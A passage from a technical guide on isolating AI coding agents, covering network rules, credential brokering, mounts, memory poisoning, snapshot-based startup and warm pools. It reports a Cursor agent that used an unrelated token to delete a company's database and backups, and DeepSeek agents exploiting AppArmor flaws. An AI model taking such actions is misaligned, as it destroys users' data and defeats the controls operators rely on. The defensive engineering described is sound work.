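DeepSeek's platform runs millions of sandboxes at once, as containers inside virtual machines. Each sandbox has its own profile in AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and functions a program can use. Each also has its own network policy written in eBPF, which lets small programs run in the kernel and check network traffic. Separate policies are useful because one task may need a test server that another should never reach. DeepSeek also divides its machines into groups to separate experiments, mainly so that one task cannot exhaust resources that unrelated work needs.

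DeepSeek's method gives finer control, while OpenAI's is better prepared for a control to fail. DeepSeek reports that its agents had exploited flaws in AppArmor itself. An agent that took over the kernel enforcing its network policy could probably remove the policy too, and the paper doesn't describe a second network layer behind it. It also doesn't report how many attempts the policies stopped. An operator with varied tasks should combine the two methods, using a policy for each sandbox and a simpler, stricter firewall around all of them.

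### A rule set for installing packages and opening pull requests

The shop's agent reads public issues, may need a new package to fix the date bug, and must submit its change as a pull request. It can do all of this through one network connection from the sandbox.

| Connection | Rule while the agent works |
|---|---|
| Package mirror | Read only, through a gateway that adds an identity unique to this run |
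| Public internet | Closed, both by name and by numerical address |
| Name resolution | None in the sandbox, since the gateway finds the mirror |
| Metadata service and internal addresses | Closed, including any route through the gateway |
| Other sandboxes | Closed |
| Source repository | No connection, because the sandbox starts with a copy of the code |
| Model service | No connection, because the harness outside makes these calls |

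The gateway enforces the rules first. The cloud provider's firewall then limits the machine itself to the gateway, and nothing in the sandbox has permission to change either one. A run goes as follows:

1. A trusted job creates a new sandbox, copies in the repository and installs the project's usual packages from the mirror.
2. The agent reads the issue, which the harness supplies as text, and edits the code.
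3. The agent requests a time-zone package. If the mirror has it, the installation proceeds. If not, the agent gets an error that names the missing package, and the request goes on a list for a person to review.
4. The agent runs the tests, saves its changes and a description, and stops. The harness collects both, and the operator destroys the sandbox.
5. A separate job checks the result and opens the pull request with a token that works only for this repository.
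6. A person decides whether to merge it.

Step 5 follows GitHub's design, described earlier, for agents that read public issues. GitHub's checks also remove secrets and can remove web links. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge pull requests automatically, so the shop must leave that option off.

When an agent opens a pull request, the project's automated tests usually start and run the agent's code on a different machine. If that machine has open internet access or a publishing credential, the code gains access that the sandbox blocked. The machine therefore needs the same network rules as the sandbox.

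Aident points out that a failed connection is not enough to prove isolation, because a secure setup must also let approved traffic through. The shop should therefore confirm that an ordinary package installs, and then try these actions with administrator rights inside the sandbox:

- look up an unapproved name
- connect to a public numerical address without using a name
- contact the metadata service
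- write a file to the mirror, then look for it from a second sandbox
- request a package the mirror lacks, and check outside the sandbox whether anything contacted the internet

The last two tests cover the weaknesses in OpenAI's package service. The shop should run them in a disposable environment with no real credentials.

Maintaining a mirror may be too much work for a small team. Because the shop's project is public and its sandbox holds no secrets, the shop could instead let the gateway make read-only requests to the download paths of one public registry. The agent would then get new packages without waiting, but it could also install a malicious package that had just been published. For a private repository, the mirror is worth the effort because requests to a public registry could leak parts of the code.

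## Handling credentials, files and stored instructions

The shop's open-source agent can work without secrets because its code is public. An agent that works on private code or data must authenticate to other services, and the easiest way is to put a password or access token in the sandbox, where any program that runs can find it.

In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to reports in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume. The token was created to manage web domains, but Railway (2026), the company that hosted the database, describes it as long-lived and valid for the whole account. Railway recovered the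 data.

### Using a service without holding its secret

In credential brokering, a program outside the sandbox uses the secret on the agent's behalf. A typical request works like this:

1. The operator keeps the real secret outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, for example, leaves it in the keychain, the password store of the user's own computer.
2. When a session starts, the broker issues a short-lived token that works only for that session and covers only what the task needs. The agent's code can read this token but not the secret.
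3. The agent sends a request, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks the token, the destination and the action. An example policy from NVIDIA lets an agent read from GitHub's programming interface but not write to it, and records the reason for each refusal.
4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real credential and forwards it. Docker's proxy decides whether the request matches a known service, which header (a labelled line in a web request) to write, and which secret to insert.
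5. When the task ends or something looks wrong, the operator revokes the session's token. The user's own access keeps working, because Anthropic made Cowork's session tokens separately revocable.

Because this proxy has to decrypt the traffic, Anthropic's guide to secure deployment offers a custom tool as an alternative. The agent passes the tool a request, such as a database query, and a service outside the sandbox logs in and runs it. However, someone has to write a tool for each service the agent uses.

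Credential brokering is far from universal. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that agent systems still handle secrets in improvised ways.

A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. In October 2026, an intruder at Railway decrypted stored customer settings, which often include passwords and keys. The theft affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026). A broker that creates short-lived tokens on demand exposes less in a breach than one that stores permanent passwords, but it must still protect any key it uses to create them.

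Operators should also test that revoking credentials works, as Cline now does. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns customers of the database service Prisma Postgres that creating a new connection string does not disable the old one.

### What brokering does not prevent

An agent that cannot read a database password can still run a harmful query if the broker allows it. PocketOS would still have lost its database if a proxy had held the token and permitted deletions.

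In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for checking at each tool call whether the person behind the task authorized that particular action. Their review of 89 sources identifies two main gaps in current systems: enforcing these decisions while the agent runs, and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. For instance, looking up one order may be harmless, but 50,000 lookups would copy the shop's customer list. A broker can enforce a limit on rows or requests once someone has chosen it.

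The service can also make mistakes reversible. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. The delay protects against faulty scripts as well as agents, and it doesn't require anyone to recognize the request as a mistake when it is made.

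### The user's identity or the agent's own

An agent that uses its user's identity can do whatever that user can, and the service records its actions as the user's. This needs almost no setup, which is probably why it is common. In *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Markovic (2026) reports that agents built inside sales and project-tracking software often run on employees' credentials and fall outside the usual identity controls.

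In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user's access also determines which branches the agent can change. The GitHub proxy described earlier originally allowed pushes only to the session's own branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, GitHub now determines which pushes to allow by applying the repository's branch rules to the access the user connected. The session can therefore bypass any rule that this access can bypass.

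GitHub gives Copilot its own identity, with the separate token described earlier, and does not let it approve or merge its own work. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who requested the work as co-author. It also signs the commit and links it to the session's log, so a reviewer can see who asked for a change and how the agent made it.

A separate identity works less well when many people share one agent with broad permissions. Diagrid, which sells infrastructure for agents, points out that the audit log then shows only the agent's account. The agent may also do things for a person that the person isn't allowed to do. For example, an employee without access to salary data could ask an agent that has access.

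A delegated token names the user as the person represented and the agent as the one acting. To get one under RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging tokens, the agent gives an authorization server proof of the user's identity and its own. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* extends the idea to a chain in which one agent asks another to complete a user's task. The receiving service should then allow only what both the user and the agent may do, and it has to enforce that limit itself.

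There is no settled practice yet for giving agents credentials. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, in a NIST draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST is still collecting comments. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing keys in hardware, so that software cannot copy them, and having a person sign limits for each agent. Anthropic expects a blend of inherited and separate identity. For an unattended agent in a company, the best choice now is to give the agent its own identity and record the person who started each task. A developer who supervises an agent on a laptop can reasonably lend it some of their own access.

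### Choosing which folders to mount

A mount makes a folder from outside the sandbox available inside it. The safest choice is to mount only the folder the task needs, with the fewest permissions that let the work proceed. Cowork offers three modes:

- **Read-only** suits reference documents and code that the agent only has to analyze.
- **Read-write** suits a disposable copy, or a folder with a good backup.
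- **Read-write without delete** suits a user's own documents, where the agent should add or edit files but not remove any. An agent might still ruin a document by overwriting its contents, so this mode doesn't replace a backup.

Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may mount in Cowork.

An agent with read-only access to a folder can still read any secret in it. Anthropic's deployment guide lists common places to check for secrets, including `.env` settings files, private keys and the folders where cloud tools keep their logins. It suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

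Filtering files by name is less reliable. When Claude Code uploads a local repository to a cloud session from a Mac or Linux computer, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials. Anthropic warns that on Windows it uploads those changes. Neither version would catch a password in `notes.txt`, or one that someone had already committed.

GitHub's system for agents that read public issues mounts the machine's whole disk read-only, so that agents can use the compilers and other tools already on it, and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub presents this as a compromise between security and usefulness, but a sensitive folder stays readable if nobody thought to cover it.

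A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can defeat any of these choices. A path that appears to be inside the approved folder may lead to the user's passwords. The program that controls access must resolve every link and then check the real location. It should also open the exact file it checked, because the agent could change the link after the check.

### Files that leave the sandbox

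A file the agent wrote should have no more authority outside the sandbox than the agent had inside it. Editors, build tools and automated test services may run instructions they find in a project, and they usually have more access than the agent did. If one of them runs instructions in the agent's file, the agent has in effect used that program's permissions without escaping the sandbox.

The safest approach is to keep the agent's changes separate until someone has checked them. Docker offers a direct mode, in which the agent edits the developer's own files, and a clone mode, in which it edits a copy inside the sandbox. In clone mode, the agent can read the original files but not change them, and its edits stay in the sandbox until the developer fetches them or the agent pushes them to a remote repository. An overlay filesystem similarly saves changes to any folder in a separate layer, which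 a person can inspect, apply or discard.

A check of an agent's changes should cover scripts and settings as well as the code the agent was asked to change. Trusted programs should not process the files automatically until that check is complete. By default, GitHub runs no automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person with write access has reviewed them and approved the run.

### Project settings and the trust prompt

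Files can also carry instructions into a harness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of the three flaws mentioned earlier, in which Claude Code acted on project files too early. In the clearest case, it read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include commands to run automatically, so opening a stranger's repository in Claude Code could run the stranger's code on the developer's computer.

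Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads or acts on project settings, and Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet. The timing of the prompt matters more than its wording, because a warning cannot help if the harness has already acted on the settings.

Claude Code shows the prompt only in interactive sessions. Nobody is present to answer it when an agent runs unattended, so the operator should supply the harness's settings from outside the repository and configure the harness to ignore any settings in the project. If a team needs project settings, it should review changes to them as carefully as changes to its release scripts.

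### Harmful instructions in memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or how to run a project's tests. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called `CLAUDE.md`. If an agent saves an instruction from a malicious web page, it will load that instruction every time it starts. Replacing the sandbox won't remove the instruction if the notes are stored outside it.

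Any agent that reads untrusted text and can write to its own memory is exposed to what Anthropic calls persistent memory poisoning. The risk also covers mounted folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. Anthropic lists it as a growing threat but reports no incident or measurement, so its frequency is unknown.

Saving a note can also hide where its contents came from. An instruction copied from an untrusted web page may later look like the agent's own conclusion. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's report more than the raw material the sub-agent read, and saved notes likewise should not be trusted more than their sources.

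Anthropic expects wider use of filters that inspect stored memory and instructions at the start of each session. Because filters miss some attacks, an operator should also limit who can write to memory. The operator can make an unattended agent's instructions read-only and have the agent propose additions for a person to approve. Each note should include its source and date, and different users and projects should have separate memories. After a suspected attack, the operator should restore the memory to a version saved before the attack.

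### A worked example: private code, a database and a pull request

Suppose some of the shop's customers see the wrong delivery date at checkout. The agent needs to read the private checkout code, look for a pattern in recent orders and propose a fix. Only employees can start the agent. Because it can read private data and publish a change, Meta's rule forbids it to read untrusted text, including the delivery notes customers type into their orders.

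| Access | Scope | Where the secret stays | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Read this repository only | A setup job outside the sandbox | Revoked once the job has copied the code |
| Database | Read order numbers, dates and time zones, up to 1,000 rows per task | A query tool outside the sandbox | One hour, or until the task ends |
| Pull request | Push one new branch and open one pull request | A separate publishing job | Issued after checks on the change, revoked once the pull request is open |
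| Model service | This session's calls | The harness | Until the session ends |

| Folder | Mode | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the checkout code | Read-write | Deleted with the sandbox after the harness collects the changes |
| Invented test data | Read-only | Deleted with the sandbox |
| Instructions and memory | Read-only | Kept, and changed only after a person's review |
| The developer's own folders | Not mounted | None |

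Some services can enforce these scopes directly. Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, for example, describes settings that limit a GitHub token to chosen repositories and permissions. A token that can push may still be able to push to every branch, so the shop also needs a main-branch protection rule that the publishing job cannot bypass.

According to Datta, Prisma Postgres credentials cannot be read-only or limited to certain tables. If the shop uses a service like that, it should copy the three permitted columns into a separate database and give the query tool access only to the copy.

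The publishing job opens the pull request under the agent's name and credits the employee who started the task. The query tool records both names with every query. If the agent puts order numbers in the pull request, only people who can already read the private repository will see them, and the row cap limits how many the agent can disclose.

Before relying on this setup, the shop should revoke the database token halfway through a trial task. The agent's next query should fail while the employee's own login still works. If both fail, the agent was still using the employee's access.

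## Starting environments quickly

Before the shop's agent can look for the delivery-date bug, a platform has to find it a machine, put the checkout code and its packages there, and run a first command. The developer who started the agent waits through all of this. In a laboratory, a batch of training work may wait for thousands of sandboxes while expensive GPUs sit idle. Vendors usually advertise the boot time, which is often one of the shortest parts of the wait.

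### What happens during start-up

1. A scheduler finds a machine with room. DeepSeek's platform discards unsuitable machines, samples a few of the rest at random and takes the least busy, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, explain. If every request went to the single least busy machine, a burst would overload it.
2. The machine fetches the disk image, unless it already has a copy.
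3. The container or virtual machine boots.
4. The platform restores the task's own files, such as the repository.
5. Programs start and load their packages. A Python script that uses pandas, a library for working with tables, has to load and run much of the library's code before its own first line does anything useful.
6. The sandbox connects to the harness and runs its first command.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026) timed a sandbox start on a machine that had no part of the container image. The image held pandas and two other Python packages, and was fetched over a 1-gigabit connection. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the image layer that contained the three packages took 15.0 seconds, starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1 seconds, and everything else took 0.3 seconds. The 125 milliseconds that vendors quote for a Firecracker boot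 would be less than 1% of the total.

On Amazon's Lambda service, preparing the customer's code can also take much longer than booting the machine. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports a boot time of about 200 milliseconds, including network setup. Downloading and preparing the customer's code then took from 20 milliseconds to 60 seconds, and most of that time depended on what the customer's program did when it started. For coding agents, the blog tianpan.co compares the 200 milliseconds that a pre-booted machine saves with the 40 seconds it takes to install a JavaScript project's packages.

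### Measuring time to the first useful command

Startup measurements should run from the request for a sandbox to the first useful command that succeeds, as when comparing isolation boundaries. For the shop, that command could be one date test, which needs the repository, the right packages and the test data. Timing a command that only prints "hello" can understate startup time, because the command can succeed before any of these are in place. Measurements that stop when the platform reports a sandbox as ready can also understate it, because the agent may still have to copy the repository.

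The team should record both the median start time and the 99th percentile, which only one start in 100 exceeds. Rivet's *Benchmarks* gives a median of 440 milliseconds for a minimal command on E2B, but 3,150 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Rivet competes with E2B, so these figures are only an illustration, but gaps of this size matter to agents that start many sandboxes. A task that starts 40 sandboxes has a 33% chance of at least one start that slow. A batch of thousands will almost certainly include some and may have to wait for them.

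A trial should include several hundred starts, because with only a hundred, a single slow start would determine the 99th percentile. It should include starts on an empty machine, during a normal working hour and during a burst. Timing each part of a start separately shows where the delay is.

*gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports that Google's cloud can start 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of machines, or about 5,800 per second. This rate does not measure how long one sandbox containing a project takes to start, which is what a developer needs to know.

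| Slow part | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching an image that many tasks use | Keep the image on every machine | Disk space |
| Fetching large images that few tasks share | Load parts of the image on demand | Files can be slow to open during the task |
| Starting programs and loading packages | Restore a memory snapshot | Storage, and copies that begin with identical memory |
| Several parts at once | Keep a warm pool | Idle memory, and no help once a burst has emptied the pool |

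### Keeping images nearby, or fetching only part of them

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the image on each machine, so that the machine fetches it again only when the image changes. This works well for a company with a few projects.

Keeping images on each machine for reuse works badly for a laboratory whose tasks each have their own repository and packages. In one week, DeepSeek's containers and microVMs used more than 130 terabytes of images and task files, far more than one machine could hold. A typical container image was used for only three sandboxes within a task, and a typical microVM image for one. Huang and colleagues point out that copying images in advance would only move the work earlier, because the machines would still have to transfer and store all the data.

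Most of an image's data is never used. In DeepSeek's sample, programs read between 4.2% and 13.3% of it, depending on the programming language. Lambda's engineers cite an earlier study that found containers needed 6.4% of their data to start. Lambda also needed to avoid complete downloads because it can start 15,000 containers a second for one customer. With images of up to 10 gigabytes, that could mean moving 150 terabytes every second.

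Brooker, Danilov and colleagues (2023), in *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda*, describe the alternative:

1. When a customer uploads an image, Lambda turns it into a virtual disk and cuts the disk into chunks of 512 kibibytes (about half a megabyte). It names each chunk after its contents, so identical chunks from different images need only one stored copy.
2. A new microVM starts at once with a disk that appears complete, although the machine may hold none of the data.
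3. When a program reads a file, software outside the microVM looks for the chunk on the same machine, then in a cache shared by nearby machines, and finally in Amazon's main storage.
4. Anything the program writes goes to a separate area on the machine. The shared chunks never change, so many microVMs can use them safely.

Over one week, 67% of the chunks came from the machine's own cache, 32% from the shared cache, and only 0.06% from main storage. A typical fetch took about half a millisecond from the shared cache and 36 milliseconds from main storage.

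Customers share chunks but must not be able to read each other's files. Lambda therefore encrypts each chunk with a key calculated from the chunk's contents, so identical chunks remain identical after encryption. It encrypts each image's list of keys with a key specific to the customer.

On-demand loading replaces one long download with many small ones, any of which can be slow. If one fetch in 1,000 is unusually slow, a start that needs 1,000 chunks has a 63% chance of including at least one slow fetch. Lambda reduces the delay by splitting each chunk into five coded pieces, any four of which are enough to rebuild it. The machine requests all five and doesn't wait for the slowest. This takes 25% more cache space and 25% more requests.

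The whole platform also comes to depend on the shared cache. Because Lambda's caches normally serve more than 99.8% of requests, emptying them could send up to 500 times the usual traffic to main storage. Slower starts would then lead customers' applications to request more containers, which could keep the system overloaded. Lambda limits how many containers can be starting at once and refuses further requests until some of them have finished starting. Its engineers also practise starting at full load with an empty cache. A smaller operator can do the same before relying on a cache.

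DeepSeek compared the methods by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines for a real evaluation. The evaluation took over 60 minutes with complete downloads. It took about 35 minutes with on-demand loading, the same as when every image was already on the machines. On-demand loading also wrote 57% less data to each machine's disk, which leaves more disk capacity for sandboxes already running.

How the platform delivers the task's files also affects how long a run takes. DeepSeek could already send a repository and its tools as a compressed archive, which every sandbox had to unpack. In a test with prerecorded commands, the whole run took 79 minutes with these archives and 45 minutes when the sandboxes opened the same files directly from a shared, read-only disk image.

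### Restoring memory instead of repeating the start

Programs take time to load even when file access is fast. A platform can load them once, save the sandbox's memory as a snapshot, and start later sandboxes from that snapshot. Firecracker restored a microVM in as little as 4 milliseconds in tests by Brooker and colleagues.

That figure covers only the virtual machine. The platform may still have to fetch the snapshot, and it often loads memory only as programs use it, so some of the delay occurs during the first few commands. A team can include this delay by measuring the time to the first useful command.

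Restored copies can share a page of memory (a small fixed-size block) only until one of them changes it. *Aquifer* (2026) found that microVMs wrote to almost every page they touched, which limits the memory saved by sharing. The measurements came from nine small cloud functions, so coding agents may behave differently, but an operator can't count on fitting a hundred copies in the memory of a few.

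A snapshot writes everything in memory to disk, including any passwords, so an operator should take it before the sandbox receives credentials or customer data. The operator should also close open network connections first, because the server on the other end is not designed to handle a hundred copies of the same client. Whenever the packages change, the operator has to make a new snapshot.

Unlike a company with one repository, a service that runs code for the public does not know which packages to load before taking the snapshot. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 sessions in which agents worked on data analysis, debugging and similar tasks, and found that in 30.8% of them the agent needed new packages after its first turn. The agent often chooses its next step only after reading the last result, so the platform cannot work out from the first script every package the session will need.

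### Readie: a small set of shared snapshots

Readie, which Sivaraman and colleagues published in November 2026, handles this uncertainty by keeping several snapshots, each with a different set of Python packages already loaded. When a script arrives, Readie lists the packages the script imports, estimates the start-up time from each snapshot and restores the fastest. It then loads any missing packages from disk. Each script runs in its own gVisor container.

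The estimate is

`T = t_base + α × snapshot size + load time of missing packages`

Here `t_base` is the fixed time to create a sandbox, and `α` is the time to restore each megabyte of memory. The team restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the results, which gave 0.32 seconds for `t_base` and 0.0031 seconds per megabyte for `α`.

One of the team's examples is a 32 MB snapshot with four common data analysis packages. A script that needs only those packages starts in 0.32 + 0.0031 × 32 = 0.42 seconds. Another script might also need a package that takes 2.8 seconds to load, the slowest of three that the team timed from a ready-made image. A hypothetical 300 MB snapshot that includes this package would take 0.32 + 0.0031 × 300 = 1.25 seconds to restore.

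| Snapshot | Script that needs only the common packages | Script that also needs the slow package |
|---|---|---|
| 32 MB | 0.42 seconds | 0.42 + 2.80 = 3.22 seconds |
| 300 MB | 1.25 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

The larger snapshot saves almost two seconds for the script that needs the slow package and adds 0.83 seconds to the other. If the platform could keep only one snapshot, the larger would be faster on average if more than about 30% of scripts needed the slow package. Adding a package to a snapshot speeds up scripts that use it if it increases the snapshot's size by less than about 320 MB for each second of loading it avoids. If the platform has room for both snapshots, it can give each script the faster one.

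Readie extends this comparison to thousands of combinations. It starts with the package lists of 15,299 scripts, some public and some written by language models, and repeatedly adds the snapshot that would save the most total time and still fit in the storage limit. This method is not guaranteed to find the best possible set, but a slower one that tried swapping snapshots improved the result by at most 7% on the same scripts.

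The team then timed 1,535 other scripts of the same kinds, allowing each method 15 GB of storage. The averages below are the team's totals divided by the number of scripts.

| Method | Total start-up time | Average per script | Compared with Readie | Start-up plus running the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages for every script | 7.31 hours | 17.1 seconds | 22 times as long | 9.85 hours |
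| One large image with nearly every package | 2.07 hours | 4.9 seconds | 6.3 times as long | 4.73 hours |
| A separate snapshot for each set of packages | 0.98 hours | 2.3 seconds | 3 times as long | 3.88 hours |
| Readie, with 33 snapshots | 0.33 hours | 0.8 seconds | | 2.96 hours |

The largest advantage is over installing packages every time, which a careful operator would already avoid. The threefold advantage over separate snapshots depends on the storage limit. Those snapshots needed 279 GB, more than the limit allowed, so the machine fetched most of them over a network. When the team stored all 279 GB on the machine, the two methods started equally fast. That much disk space is not expensive, but a platform cannot make a separate snapshot for a combination of packages it has never encountered. Readie's shared snapshots can still help with new combinations.

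The snapshots help less when the scripts are unfamiliar. On 832 scripts that a different agent wrote without access to the planning data, Readie's average start-up time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds, and its 95th percentile rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds. Readie was still 3.3 times as fast as the large image, but an operator whose users run unusual scripts should plan the snapshots from those scripts and monitor the slowest starts.

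The team also recorded the code an agent ran on 1,084 data-analysis tasks and replayed it in Readie and in the three benchmarks' own sandboxes. Total start-up time was 1.23 hours in the benchmarks' sandboxes and 0.14 hours in Readie, a reduction of about 3.6 seconds per task. Start-up and execution together took a quarter less time in Readie. The replays leave out the time the model spends generating text, so a user would notice a smaller improvement.

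Readie suits a data-analysis chatbot, which runs many short Python scripts with overlapping packages. It would do little for the shop's coding agent, which mostly waits for one project's installation and test services, so a snapshot of that project would work better. Loading some packages changes how others behave, so a script could get a different result because of a package it doesn't use. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the shared snapshots.

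### How many sandboxes to keep ready

A warm pool removes most of the wait by preparing sandboxes before anyone requests them. When a request arrives, the platform hands over a ready sandbox and starts preparing a replacement. The smallest useful pool size is roughly the request rate multiplied by the time it takes to prepare a replacement.

Suppose a company's staff start 30 agents a minute, and preparing a sandbox with the project installed takes 60 seconds. Staff would use an average of 30 sandboxes while one is being prepared, so a pool of 30 sandboxes prepared in advance would run out often. If requests arrive independently, a pool of 45 would leave fewer than one request in 100 waiting. At 4 GB of memory each, 45 idle sandboxes would reserve 180 GB.

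Now suppose an evaluation requests 200 sandboxes at once, and the platform can begin preparing five new ones per second. The first 45 requests get a sandbox immediately. The other 155 wait at least a minute, and the last waits 91 seconds. The median wait across all 200 requests is 71 seconds, even though the pool almost never ran out on an ordinary day. Anyone who requests a sandbox in the meantime joins the same queue. If the platform refills the pool before serving the queue, every queued request waits nine seconds longer.

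A pool large enough for 200 would solve this but sit idle most of the time. Since people usually schedule evaluations, the operator can enlarge the pool two minutes beforehand and shrink it afterwards. For unpredictable bursts, a separate pool or a limit on each user at least keeps one person's evaluation from delaying everyone else.

Serving many projects makes the pool considerably more expensive. If the same 30 requests a minute came evenly from 100 projects, each with its own packages, every project would need three waiting sandboxes to give the same assurance, for a total of 300 instead of 45. tianpan.co describes such a pool as a cache that should hold popular environments but never rare ones. A platform can keep sandboxes ready for the busiest projects and use saved disk images or snapshots for the others, because storage costs less than idle memory.

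Some tools reuse the sandboxes in a pool instead of replacing them after each run. ms-enclave's *sandbox pool* recommends calculating the pool size by multiplying requests per second by the average run time in seconds, because each sandbox returns to the pool when its run ends. With 30 requests a minute and 20-second runs, ten sandboxes would be enough on average. But reuse can expose one run's leftover files or programs to the next, so it is unsuitable for untrusted code from different customers.

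### Kubernetes's Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project, provides warm pools as a standard feature. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it in November as an official part of Kubernetes. It has developed quickly since then; Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates* listed version 0.4.3 in May, and the project's documentation now uses version 1.0.2. Its API is still labeled beta, so operators should pin the version they use and test each upgrade.

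The project adds four kinds of object to a Kubernetes cluster:

- A Sandbox is one environment, with a stable name and, if the operator wants it, storage that survives a restart.
- A SandboxTemplate describes how to build one.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of sandboxes ready from a template.
- A SandboxClaim requests a sandbox from the pool.

The warm pool works with whichever isolation boundary the operator chooses. Kubernetes's examples are gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

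Warm pools avoid cold starts only while they have sandboxes left, although a Kubernetes project blog post (2026) describes them as "effectively eliminating cold starts". Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* puts the sustained refill limit at about 70 to 85 sandboxes per second for each pool. At that rate, a single pool would need at least 12 to 14 seconds to refill after a burst of 1,000 requests.

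Refilling a pool can also slow down the requests it is meant to serve. By default, the software may create up to 300 replacements in one batch, and these compete with new requests for the cluster's central server. In a bad case, this competition leaves the pool empty. Kubernetes advises busy operators to limit refills to 100 per second, give requests priority, and divide a pool once it serves more than about 30 requests per second. The refill limit is off by default, so operators who expect bursts have to set it.

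The project's load test measures the time from a request until the sandbox reports that it is ready. Its default targets are one second at the median and five seconds at the 99th percentile. The test can help a team find problems in the cluster, but the team still needs its own test that ends with a useful command.

*GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) reports that Google's hosted version of Agent Sandbox reduced the time to the first command from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds in Google's own benchmarks. With a warm pool, the longest wait fell from 7.5 minutes to under 10 seconds. The French AI company Mistral runs the service in production. Google has an interest in showing large improvements, but improvements of this size are plausible for large images that the pool has already loaded.

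### Copies that produce the same random numbers

Restoring several sandboxes from one memory snapshot, as Readie does, can make them produce the same "random" numbers, a hazard that an ordinary start does not have. Computers usually produce random numbers by calculating a long sequence from a secret value, called a seed, and a snapshot includes the current position in that sequence.

Suppose ten of the shop's agents start from one snapshot, and each saves its test results under a random name in shared storage. If all ten generate the same name, nine sets of results could disappear without an error message. Many services also use a random identifier to recognize repeated requests, so they might ignore one agent's order as a duplicate of another's.

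The consequences for encryption are worse because two copies may create the same secret key. Some common encryption methods also require a number that is never used twice with the same key, and repeating it can let an attacker recover information or forge messages. Brooker and colleagues cite earlier research demonstrating attacks on encrypted web connections that exploited reused virtual machine snapshots.

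After a restore, every random number generator in the sandbox needs a new seed to avoid continuing its old sequence. The platform gives the sandbox's kernel fresh randomness, but many languages and encryption libraries keep their own generators, which read from the kernel only at startup or from time to time. Reseeding the kernel alone would leave those generators continuing the old sequence.

A program therefore needs a way to detect that it is running in a restored copy. Microsoft's Hyper-V and some other hypervisors provide a generation ID, a number that changes when someone copies or restores the virtual machine. A library can get a new seed when it sees that the number has changed. In Amazon's tests, fetching a seed from the kernel and passing it to a program's own random number generator took about 11 microseconds, which adds almost nothing to startup time. Brooker and colleagues proposed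 a Linux version that also lets the platform wait until every program using it has confirmed the change.

They also proposed letting a program mark parts of its memory for erasure before the platform takes the snapshot. A random-number generator that detected that its saved state had been erased would request a new seed, and marked passwords and keys would stay out of the snapshot. Each of these features works only if the software above it uses it, so an operator should check which ones the chosen kernel, hypervisor and libraries support.

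Even correct reseeding does not change a random number that a program generated before the snapshot and uses afterwards. The operator should take the snapshot before programs create session keys, identifiers or connections, and delay the first task until reseeding has finished. The operator should also reset machine identifiers and clocks.

A short test can catch most mistakes. The team restores two copies of the same snapshot and has each generate a few random identifiers with every language and encryption library the project uses. If both copies produce any of the same identifiers, the snapshot is not safe to share.

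## Pausing, copying and rolling back an environment

Snapshots are also useful in the middle of a task. Suppose the agent has started the shop's services in its sandbox, loaded the test data and proposed a fix for the delivery-date bug, but the reviewer won't look at the fix for two hours. The operator could keep the sandbox running, delete it and rebuild it later, or save a snapshot of it and free the machine.

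Saved environments let agents try alternatives and recover from mistakes. If a bug has several plausible fixes, an agent can prepare one sandbox, copy it and try a different fix in each copy. If a command deletes the test data or breaks the installed packages, returning to a saved point is usually quicker and more reliable than having the agent repair the damage.

### What a save includes

Saving only files preserves the code and settings but loses everything in memory, such as running services and the data programs have loaded. Saving memory and processes as well lets each program continue from the instruction where it stopped. Some agent frameworks save less than the files.

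| What the tool saves | What it does not bring back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and completed steps | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Project files, with some or all of the conversation | Running programs and files outside the project | Hermes, Cline |
| The sandbox's files, memory and processes | Anything outside the sandbox | E2B, Cognition's Devin |

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks in each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, then restored a random save point from each run. In Hermes and Cline, 70% of the restored runs combined mismatched pieces of files and conversation. E2B had no such mismatches inside the sandbox.

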